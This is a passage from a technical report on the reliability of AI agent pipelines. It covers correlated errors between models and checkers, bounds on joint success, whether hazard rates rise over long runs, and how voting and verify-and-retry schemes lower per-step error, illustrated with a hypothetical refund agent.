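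Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the covariance identity to explain why pairing models from different families does little to stop both from accepting the same false claim. They measured how often this happens, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. For the first type, the product of the two error rates accounted for 5.4 percentage points of the average joint acceptance rate, and the covariance, which is the only part that a lower correlation reduces, accounted for 3.7.

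Like Bhardwaj and colleagues, these studies find that dependence is positive and that a different model helps. They also suggest a small benefit from a different vendor, which an experiment with one model per condition could easily miss. The correlation between different models averages 0.25 to 0.53 in the work of Kohli, Chen and Gorbett and colleagues, but it was 0.82 for Mistral Small and Gemma in the handoff. A shop should therefore not use a correlation from another study to predict how often its own agent and reviewer will fail together.

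### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Without any assumption about dependence, the success rates alone still limit how often all m components can succeed:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The upper bound holds because the components cannot all succeed together more often than the least reliable one succeeds. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, so it restates the sum bound for error budgets.

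For four components that each succeed 75% of the time, the lower bound on the probability that all four succeed is 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. With 100 tasks, this happens if the first component fails on tasks 1 to 25, the second on 26 to 50, the third on 51 to 75 and the fourth on 76 to 100. Every task then has one failed component, so none succeeds. If all four components failed on the same 25 tasks, 75% of tasks would succeed. If their failures were independent, about 32% would.

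For a short chain of reliable calls, the lower bound is close to the product, as it was with the refund agent's error budget.

The independence assumption matters a great deal for a backup, even when the components are reliable. If two leak detectors each miss 1% of leaks, they could both miss the same ones. The joint failure rate would then be 1%, which is 100 times the product of the individual rates, and the backup would be useless.

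### A floor from measured joint successes

Measuring how often pairs of components succeed together narrows the possible range for how often all of them succeed. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, each of three components succeeds on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. With the individual rates alone, the lower bound on all three succeeding together is zero.

The pair rates raise this bound considerably. The first component succeeds on 60% of tasks. The first and second both succeed on 46.5% of all tasks, and so do the first and third. Both of these groups fall within the same 60%, so they must overlap, and all three components succeed on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of tasks.

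A linear program can do this kind of calculation for any set of measurements. Three components have eight possible patterns of success and failure, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities cannot be negative, must sum to 1 and must reproduce the measured rates. The program finds the set of probabilities that meets these conditions and gives the lowest chance that all three components succeed. That chance is the best lower bound the measurements allow, because that set of probabilities could be the true one.

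Measured rates have sampling error, so the certificate replaces each rate with a Clopper-Pearson interval and divides the permitted 5% risk of error among the intervals. The program then finds the lowest value consistent with all the intervals and uses it as the floor. If every interval contains its true rate, the search includes the true combination, so the floor cannot exceed the true value. The proof assumes that tasks are independent draws from one population but makes no assumption about how the components' failures are related.

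Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated a certified lower bound on how often four agents that used the same model would all succeed, using results from 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. The bound was 24.55% when calculated from the success rates of individual agents and pairs, and rose to 41.16% when the rates at which each group of three succeeded together were added. Most of the remaining gap is due to sampling error. Without it, the same rates would place the answer between 52.7% and 53.4%.

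Direct counting would have been better here. All four agents ran on the same tasks, so the shop could compute a Clopper-Pearson lower limit of about 50% from the 53.3%. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend direct counting when complete runs are available and intend the linear program for when they are not. The linear program also becomes impractical for long chains, because the number of patterns doubles with each added component.

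### Why a fitted model can get worse with more data

A dependence model can also fill in the missing information. The Gaussian one-factor copula, a standard choice in reliability work, assumes that a single hidden quantity, such as task difficulty, makes all the components more or less likely to fail. Engineers can fit it to the rates for individual components and pairs, then calculate how often all the components succeed together.

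The next table shows two sets of probabilities for the three-component example. Both have the same individual and pair rates, so no test that uses only those rates could tell them apart.

| Outcome | Fitted model | Worst case from the linear program |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Exactly two succeed | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 18.5% | 0% |
| None succeeds | 20.4% | 26.5% |

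If the worst case holds, the fitted model overstates the chance of complete success by 6.2 percentage points. A lower confidence limit subtracts a margin for sampling error, and with few runs that margin may be large enough to cover the gap. With n runs, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but the gap stays the same. With enough runs, the lower limit is therefore almost always above the true value.

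Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this 200 times at each of four sample sizes. A valid 95% lower limit should be at or below the true value in about 95% of simulations.

| Runs | Limit valid when the model is right | Limit valid when the worst case is true |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The linear program's floor was valid in all 1,600 simulations.

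They chose the worst case deliberately, so the simulation does not show how often real agents depart from a fitted model. All 67 models in Chen's study were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while two Gaussian copulas fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% and 2.3%. The count is small, and errors in the answer key could account for some of the 17, but the result suggests that a fitted model can understate joint failure by about half.

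Chen attributes the excess to problems that no model can solve. Under a Gaussian copula, the predicted chance that all models fail falls towards zero as models are added. But if 5% of problems are too hard for every model, the true rate never falls below 5%. Consistent with this, the fitted copula was accurate for pairs of models and became less accurate as the group grew.

How often models fail together also depends on the form of the answer. At least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly in multiple-choice form, where a weak model can guess correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the questions. Agents usually write their own answers, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often they fail together.

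Chen also proves that for three or more models, individual and pairwise error rates are not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. A shop that relies on an agent and two backups therefore has to run all three on the same tasks and count the tasks on which all three fail.

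## Whether the error rate stays constant in long runs

Short tests are cheaper than long ones, so a shop might test its agent on 20 stock records and calculate from the results how it would do on 200. That calculation needs an assumption about the hazard rate, the chance that the agent fails at the next step given that it has not failed so far. If S(n) is the probability of getting through n steps without a failure, the hazard at step n is

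h(n) = 1 − S(n)/S(n − 1).

If the hazard h is constant, S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ, the product form for a chain of equally reliable calls. With h = 0.1%, the agent gets through 20 records in 98% of runs and 200 records in 82%. The 200-record figure will be lower if the hazard rises during a run and higher if it falls.

### Ord's half-life and its withdrawal

Much of the debate about hazard rates uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR runs agents on tasks, mostly in software, and records how long people take to complete the same tasks. An agent's 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

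Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human time. This would make sense if a task were a series of subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole. Success would then decay like a radioactive isotope, with T₅₀ as the half-life:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability p:

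T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

The factor is 0.32 for 80% success and 0.0145, about one seventieth, for 99%. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis because of a new analysis that fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve has the form

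S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model's fitted k was below 1. Ord gives a typical value of 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

METR uses a log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^β), which fits about as well. The next table applies all three curves to a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

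| Curve | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree on the four-hour task, but their 99% horizons, the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, differ by a factor of 12. In the real fits, Ord reports a factor of 20 and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". A team that tolerates a 1% failure rate therefore cannot use such a curve to determine the longest task it can safely give an agent.

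### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The curve can fall even when the hazard within each task is constant. This would happen if half of all tasks were easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half were hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent failure rate per half hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
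| 30 minutes | 91.7% | 50.0% | 70.9% | 29% |
| 1 hour | 84.1% | 25.0% | 54.5% | 23% |
| 2 hours | 70.7% | 6.3% | 38.5% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 50.0% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 10% |

The apparent failure rate falls by two thirds because nearly all of the agent's successes on longer tasks are on easy ones. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) assumes that every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k and that tasks differ only in a multiplier for difficulty. It proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β is then consistent with every k from β upwards, and that a fitted Weibull shape is likewise only a lower limit on k. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task, and measuring the curve more precisely would not show which is correct.

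### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice can help show whether the hazard rises within a task. In the example above, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is (0.841² + 0.25²)/2 = 38.5%. This equals the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks, because two separate hours at a constant hazard carry the same risk as two consecutive ones. If the hazard rose within a task, single two-hour runs would succeed less often than pairs of one-hour runs.

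In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed is S(2^(1/k) × t), so comparing this curve (pass^2 in agent benchmarks) with the single-run curve S(t) gives an estimate of k. The method assumes that runs of one task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

Interpreting k as a change in hazard during a task also requires assuming that the task's first steps are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-record tasks and 60% of 48-record tasks. It may get through the first 24 records of the longer tasks 90% of the time and then complete the rest in only 67% of those runs, so the hazard rises during the task. Or it may get through each half of the longer task 77.5% of the time, so the hazard is constant within the task but higher than in the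 shorter one. Both give a 60% completion rate. Recording whether each run is still correct after 24 records would show which explanation is right.

### Four experiments on the prefix assumption

Zhao tested the assumption with a chain of small sums, xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ. The model received the starting value and the lists of a's and b's and had to output every x. The short task was the first half of the long one. Each of the four preregistered experiments used 100 new chains and ran each chain eight times at each length. The table shows how much less often the model got the shared steps right when they were part of the longer task.

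| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Drop in success on the shared steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Breakdown by cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
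| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The assumption did not hold in any test. In the replication at the recommended settings, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model failed between steps 19 and 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

Longer input lists seem to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, they accounted for a drop of 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more values accounted for 1.3 points, and an extra instruction in some prompts offset 3.3 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop. Some of that model's long runs gave no readable answer and were scored as failures, but scoring them all as correct would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

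The hazard also rose within the long runs, at least for some chains. This result doesn't depend on the prefix assumption, because it comes from comparing two checkpoints in runs of the same length. The experiments used two fairly small models on one kind of arithmetic, with no tools, so the effects may differ in size for agents.

### METR's data again

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model's k was significantly below 1 in any of the main analyses, so the evidence for a falling hazard disappears. For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the median estimate of k was about 2.6 in the older release and 1.9 in the newer one, which would mean a rising hazard. The table shows how many of these models had a k significantly above 1.

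| Runs included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs started in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row matters because runs started together may share a fault, which would make them agree more often and raise the estimate of k. The last row is more worrying because the result disappears in the newer release when the human times are measured rather than estimated.

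Zhao cites other analyses of METR's data that support the same conclusion. An anonymous paper under review also finds values of k above 1. Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. But all three analyses use only the final result of each run, so their findings are equally consistent with a hazard that is constant within each task but higher in longer tasks.

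Some evidence from agents suggests that longer tasks are harder from the start. Khanal and colleagues report that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, and DeepSeek V3's share rose from 2% to 11%. They attribute this to errors that persist from step to step. But the long and short tasks were different, so the long tasks may simply have had harder first subtasks.

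Their results also show that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to make an error. The average share of a task completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

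Models also do worse on a question when it shares a prompt with others. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected science questions that each model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put ten in one prompt. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points of accuracy. In the median trend across the open models and question sets, reasoning per question shrank as k^(−0.54), where k is here the number of questions, so each of ten questions got about 29% of its usual reasoning. Shorter reasoning cannot fully explain Zhao's result, because Qwen3-8B generated more tokens per step on the longer chains.

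### Errors that lead to more errors

Step-by-step scoring avoids the problem of mixed tasks, but only if the scores measure a hazard, meaning the error rate at each step among runs with no earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a dictionary, and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

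This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, cannot raise the hazard of a first error, because there are no earlier errors to condition on. It can increase the damage after the first error, as when the stock-record agent starts reading from the wrong row. It also raises the failure rate of tasks that tolerate one mistake but not several. The comparison with an error-free record is the relevant one for the hazard of a first error. In that comparison, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect.

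Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard of a first error directly, separately for three parts of a 400-step bookkeeping task. Qwen3-8B had to number each record, process it, and report whether its code had appeared before. In 20 runs, the three hazards behaved differently:

- The numbering had no errors in 8,000 steps.
- Errors in processing a record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data don't rule out a moderate increase.
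- The hazard for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

Part of that last rise comes from the task itself, since a code can reappear after 300 steps only if the run is already that long. The model also began to report new codes as repeats, 39 times after step 200 compared with once before it. A single hazard rate for this agent would hide these differences. Inserting irrelevant text before each step made the numbering, which had been perfect, fail in all 20 runs.

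### A claim of accelerating failure

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports 10,664 runs of nine models on four synthetic tasks. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concludes from this that the hazard rises during a run.

That average includes runs that have already gone wrong. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recover from an error. When recovery is rare, accuracy per step falls even if the hazard is constant. With a 3% hazard at each of 30 steps and no recovery, average accuracy would be 85% over the first ten steps and 46% over the last ten.

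Taken literally, the reported figures suggest that the apparent error rate fell during the runs, the opposite of the claim. If agents never recover, the share of runs still correct cannot rise. An average of 58% over the first third then means that at least 42% of runs had failed by its end, and an average of 44% over the last third means that at least 44% were still correct when it began. So at most about 24% of the runs still correct at the start of the middle third failed during it. One would expect such a fall when pooling strong and weak models on easy and hard tasks.

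The rest of the paper doesn't support a rising hazard either. A constant-hazard curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. On the one task where agents chose their own tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 7% of the time with four steps and 33% with sixteen. The table's success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per entry, so the difference could be due to chance. The paper also projects 42% success over eight steps from a reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

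The study is better evidence that success on these tasks drops quickly as the number of steps grows. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, succeeded every time on four-step tasks but only 13% of the time on sixteen-step tasks.

### From short tests to long tasks

In Zhao's pilot, extrapolating from short runs greatly overestimated accuracy on long ones. Qwen3-8B got 87% of the 24-step runs right. With a constant hazard, it should have got at least 76% of the 48-step runs right, and more if some chains were easier than others. The reported results imply that it got at most 22% right. Accuracy on the first half of the long task was 72%, already below the prediction for the whole task.

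Short tests are a safer basis for rejecting an agent than for accepting it. If an agent fails 5% of 20-record tasks, it will probably fail at least 5% of the 200-record tasks that begin with the same records. The exceptions are agents that repair their mistakes later and tasks whose early steps get easier when more steps follow.

The shop should test an agent on full-length tasks before accepting it for long ones. The zero-failure rule requires 299 clean runs for a 1% tolerance regardless of their length, so longer tasks raise only the cost per run. The horizon in the tolerance clause should be no longer than the longest task tested.

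If full-length tests are too expensive, the shop can at least check whether extrapolation is clearly wrong. It can run tasks of two lengths that share the same beginning and compare how often the agent is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. When Zhao repeatedly split the 100 chains so that each half was run at only one length, this comparison detected the difference in all splits of one experiment and 76% of splits of another. Finding no difference would not show that the later steps are safe, since the checkpoint covers only the beginning.

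The shop could also avoid long runs. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value of x₂₄, its error rate returned to that of a short task. Control code could likewise start a new run for every 20 stock records. If 299 tests without a failure support a 1% limit for one such run, and each group of records resembles those tested, the sum bound limits the failure rate for all 200 records to 10%. This works only if each run starts from correct information, so a task whose parts depend on each other needs a check at every handover.

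## Lowering the error of each call by voting and checking

The error budget for the refund agent allows each of its four calls to fail at most 0.25% of the time. On the cracked-kettle request, version A of the "decide" call fails 0.8% of the time and version B fails 2%, so neither meets that limit. The shop could look for a better model, or its control code could make the call several times and combine the answers, so that the combined answer meets the limit even though a single call doesn't.

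### Voting until one answer leads by k

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that samples answers to the same prompt until one has k more votes than any other. Suppose only two answers are possible and each sample is independently right with probability p.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one, and since one of them eventually wins,

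P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The rule is a form of Wald's sequential test. When the wrong answer is very unlikely to win, the rule takes about k/(2p − 1) samples on average.

Meyerson and colleagues tried it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For a model that gets each move right 99% of the time, the formula gives:

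| Lead required, k | Wrong moves | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves | Average samples per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

A simple majority of seven votes would need more samples than the method in the last row and succeed only 70% of the time. The lead rule needs fewer samples because it draws extra ones only on moves where the first few disagree.

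For the refund agent, a lead of two votes is enough. Version B approves a full refund with probability 0.950 and denies it with probability 0.012, so the chance that "deny" ever gets two votes ahead of "full refund" is (0.012/0.950)², or 0.016%. Adding the corresponding chance for store credit gives a failure rate of at most 0.023% on this request, which is a tenth of the budget.

### The million-move run

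Meyerson and colleagues first measured each candidate model's error rate on a random sample of moves. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small non-reasoning model, because its projected cost was thousands of dollars below that of the other commercial models. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. They then chose k = 3, the smallest lead that gave their target of a 95% chance of a perfect run. By the formula, that choice implies a measured error rate of at most 0.36% per move.

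The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. With at least three replies per move, this took more than 3.1 million calls. On its own, one perfect run shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a perfect run is at least 5%. The votes are better evidence because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially with each round, as the theory predicts.

The control code discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and requested another. About one in ten replies beyond roughly 700 tokens was wrong. In one, the model made an early mistake and then repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding replies helped mainly on moves that the model tended to get wrong repeatedly. If every move had been equally hard, the first two votes should both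 have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. Both were wrong much more often when the code allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting instead of rejecting it.

In an earlier check for repeated errors, Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. But that result is compatible with repeated errors on up to 0.03% of moves, or about 300 moves in the full puzzle.

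Move 10,241 came close to failing. It took 18 votes to reach a lead of three, so the right answer received at most ten. In the sample replies for the two wrong answers, the model mistook a peg's bottom disk for its top one and chose the same illegal move. The code counted these answers as different only because they described the resulting positions differently. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted the wrong votes together, and the right answer would not yet have had a lead of three.

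### What the puzzle supplied

Three features of the puzzle made this possible. The steps were known in advance, since every prompt contained a rule that determined the next move. The answers were easy to compare, because two replies agreed only if they contained the same numbers. And each call needed only the previous move and the current position of the disks, so the prompt stayed short. Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes MAKER as executing "a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, which they use to study long chains of calls.

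Voting works much less well when each call handles a larger piece of work. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would write 1,000 consecutive moves correctly about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote would almost never contain two correct replies that agree. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

In a smaller experiment, the model chose how to split up a multiplication, and voting was used on the splits as well as the results. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging for tasks without a fixed plan, although multiplication answers are easy to compare.

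In the refund agent, answers from the "decide" and payment calls can be compared directly, but messages to the customer can't. Patel and colleagues' Six Sigma Agent compares such replies by grouping those with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This method might well group "refund $47" with "refund $470".

### How many samples a longer chain needs

Longer chains need a larger lead, but only slightly. At p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by 99, so it supports a chain about 99 times as long. The accuracy of a single sample matters far more, as this table for a 95% chance of a perfect run shows:

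| Chance that one sample is right | Samples per step, 1,000 steps | Samples per step, 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 10 |
| 60% | 125 | 210 |
| 55% | 500 | 840 |
| 51% | 12,350 | 21,050 |

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that no cleverer way of combining samples can avoid this pattern. Let n be the number of steps, δ the permitted chance of any error, and γ the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the most likely wrong one. If at most A wrong answers are possible at each step, taking the most common answer among

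2 ln(An/δ) / γ²

samples per step is enough. They also construct a family of two-answer tasks on which any method needs, on average, at least ln(n/(8δ)) / (4γ²) samples per step. Both expressions grow with the logarithm of the chain's length and with 1/γ², so halving the gap quadruples the cost. For the million-move chain with p = 0.6, the gap is 0.2 and the two limits are about 843 and 92. MAKER's rule takes 210.

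The upper limit requires that samples be independent and that the right answer be the most likely one at every step. The lower limit covers methods that sample only at the current step, get no feedback on whether they are right, and cannot return to earlier steps. It also assumes that a mistake does not show in later outputs, so an agent that can detect its mistakes may do better than this limit.

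Zhao and colleagues also tried voting on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got about 4.9% of single steps wrong. With 15 votes per step, all six chains were correct, a result that had less than a 1% chance with single calls. But the 96 correct decisions are too few to rule out an error rate of 3% per decision. The error rate also varied sharply from one state to another, so the single value of p in these formulas did not describe the model well.

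### Errors that fresh samples repeat

Voting over fresh random seeds removes errors that the model makes occasionally, but not errors that it makes most of the time. If each sample is right with probability p = 0.4 and voting stops when one answer leads by four votes, the right answer wins only 16% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further.

Suppose the "decide" call fails 90% of the time on a difficult 1% of messages and 1.1% of the time on the rest, for an overall failure rate of 2%. Voting until one answer leads by three practically eliminates failures on the ordinary messages, but the wrong answer wins 99.9% of the time on the difficult ones. The overall failure rate falls to 1%, and more voting won't lower it.

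Repeated attempts at hard problems show how much failure can be of this second kind. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of mathematics problems to solve in one reply. On average, a single reply got both right 8.2% of the time. With up to 128 replies per pair, at least one reply got both right for only 33.3% of pairs. If every reply had an independent 8.2% chance, that figure would have been close to 100%. The comparison is rough because the settings differed between the single and repeated attempts, and the limit on reply length may have made some pairs impossible.

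The Six Sigma Agent's claim of 3.4 errors per million depends on calls failing independently, but the paper's own figures are evidence against independence. The system starts with five calls and adds more when the vote is contested, which Patel and colleagues illustrate with a 3–2 split. If each call erred independently 5% of the time, two or more of the five would be wrong on 2.3% of actions. The system added calls on about 11%. Some actions may be much harder than others, which makes failures coincide. The grouping step may also have separated right answers that differed in wording.

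Patel and colleagues also report that raising the temperature reduced the correlation between calls' errors from 0.42 to 0.18. At 0.18, their formula for correlated errors gives an error rate of at least 0.9%, no matter how many calls vote. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the calls share.

The claim has a further problem even if the calls are independent. The system stops and accepts an answer when at least four of the first five calls agree on it. At a 5% error rate per call, at least four of the five are wrong 30 times in a million. The formula behind the claim counts every wrong majority as a failure, and on that basis these early decisions alone would produce about nine times the claimed error rate. The true rate could be lower if wrong answers usually differ from each other.

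To remove a persistent error, the shop has to change the distribution the answers are drawn from. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples. Using a different model could also help, although the measured joint failures described earlier suggest the gain would often be modest.

### Checking and retrying

Another approach is to have a checker accept or reject each answer, and to ask again after a rejection. Let ε be the producer's error rate, m the share of wrong answers that the checker misses, and a the share of right answers that it rejects by mistake. An attempt yields an accepted wrong answer with probability εm and an accepted right one with probability (1 − ε)(1 − a). If every attempt has the same probabilities, the error rate among accepted answers is

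εm / (εm + (1 − ε)(1 − a)).

For version B, with the judge that misses 10% of failures and flags 2% of good runs, this is 0.002/0.9624, or 0.21%. The call now meets its 0.25% budget and takes 1.04 attempts on average.

Zhao and colleagues extend the formula to several checks that must all pass. If the checks make independent mistakes, a second check lowers version B's accepted error rate to 0.02%. But if every check misses the same 10% of errors, perhaps because producer and checker both apply the thirty-day rule wrongly, a second check catches nothing new and the accepted error rate stays at 0.21%. Ten checks would raise it to 0.25%, because they reject more right answers while still accepting every shared mistake. In general, if the checker always accepts a share s of the producer's errors, the accepted error rate cannot fall below εs.

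A check written in code is less likely to share the model's misreadings. A proof checker or a comparison of the payment with the order may also accept almost no wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses the ideal case, in which a checker may fail to respond but never certifies anything false. Errors then only leave questions unresolved, and further checks can sometimes settle them. The theory does not cover confident wrong answers or correlated failures.

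Retrying can also undo the benefit of a checker. Suppose version B's 2% failure rate comes from 2% of messages that it always gets wrong, and the checker has an independent 10% chance of missing each wrong answer. With one attempt, and a person handling any rejected case, the shop accepts a wrong answer on 0.2% of messages. This rises to 0.54% with up to three attempts and 1.3% with up to ten. If the agent retries until something passes, the shop eventually accepts a wrong answer for every one of those messages, and the failure rate returns to 2%. A low limit on retries is therefore safer when errors may be persistent.

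Liu and colleagues prove a related result for chains of steps. At any given state, retries make the agent less likely to run out of attempts, but they do not change the error rate among the answers it accepts. A guaranteed 95% chance of getting all 100 steps right requires an error rate among accepted answers below 0.051% per step. At version B's 0.21%, the chance would be at most 81%, even with unlimited retries.

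Checking every step is not always the cheapest plan. Zhao and colleagues consider an agent that checks after every k steps and, if the check fails, returns to the last accepted state. If a check costs c calls and never errs, each attempt at a segment costs k + c and succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, so a chain of n steps costs on average

(n/k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)^k.

For the 16-step arithmetic chains, with ε = 4.9% and c = 0.874, this is 31.5 calls when checking every step, 23.8 when checking every fourth, and 37.7 when checking only at the end. In the experiment, GPT-6 Astra got 51 of 100 chains right without checks. With a check every four steps, it got 99 right and used the equivalent of 25.2 calls. The check relied on ordinary code that combined four steps into one formula, and the 25.2 calls do not include that work. A refund agent would need an equally reliable way to tell whether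 several of its calls were correct.
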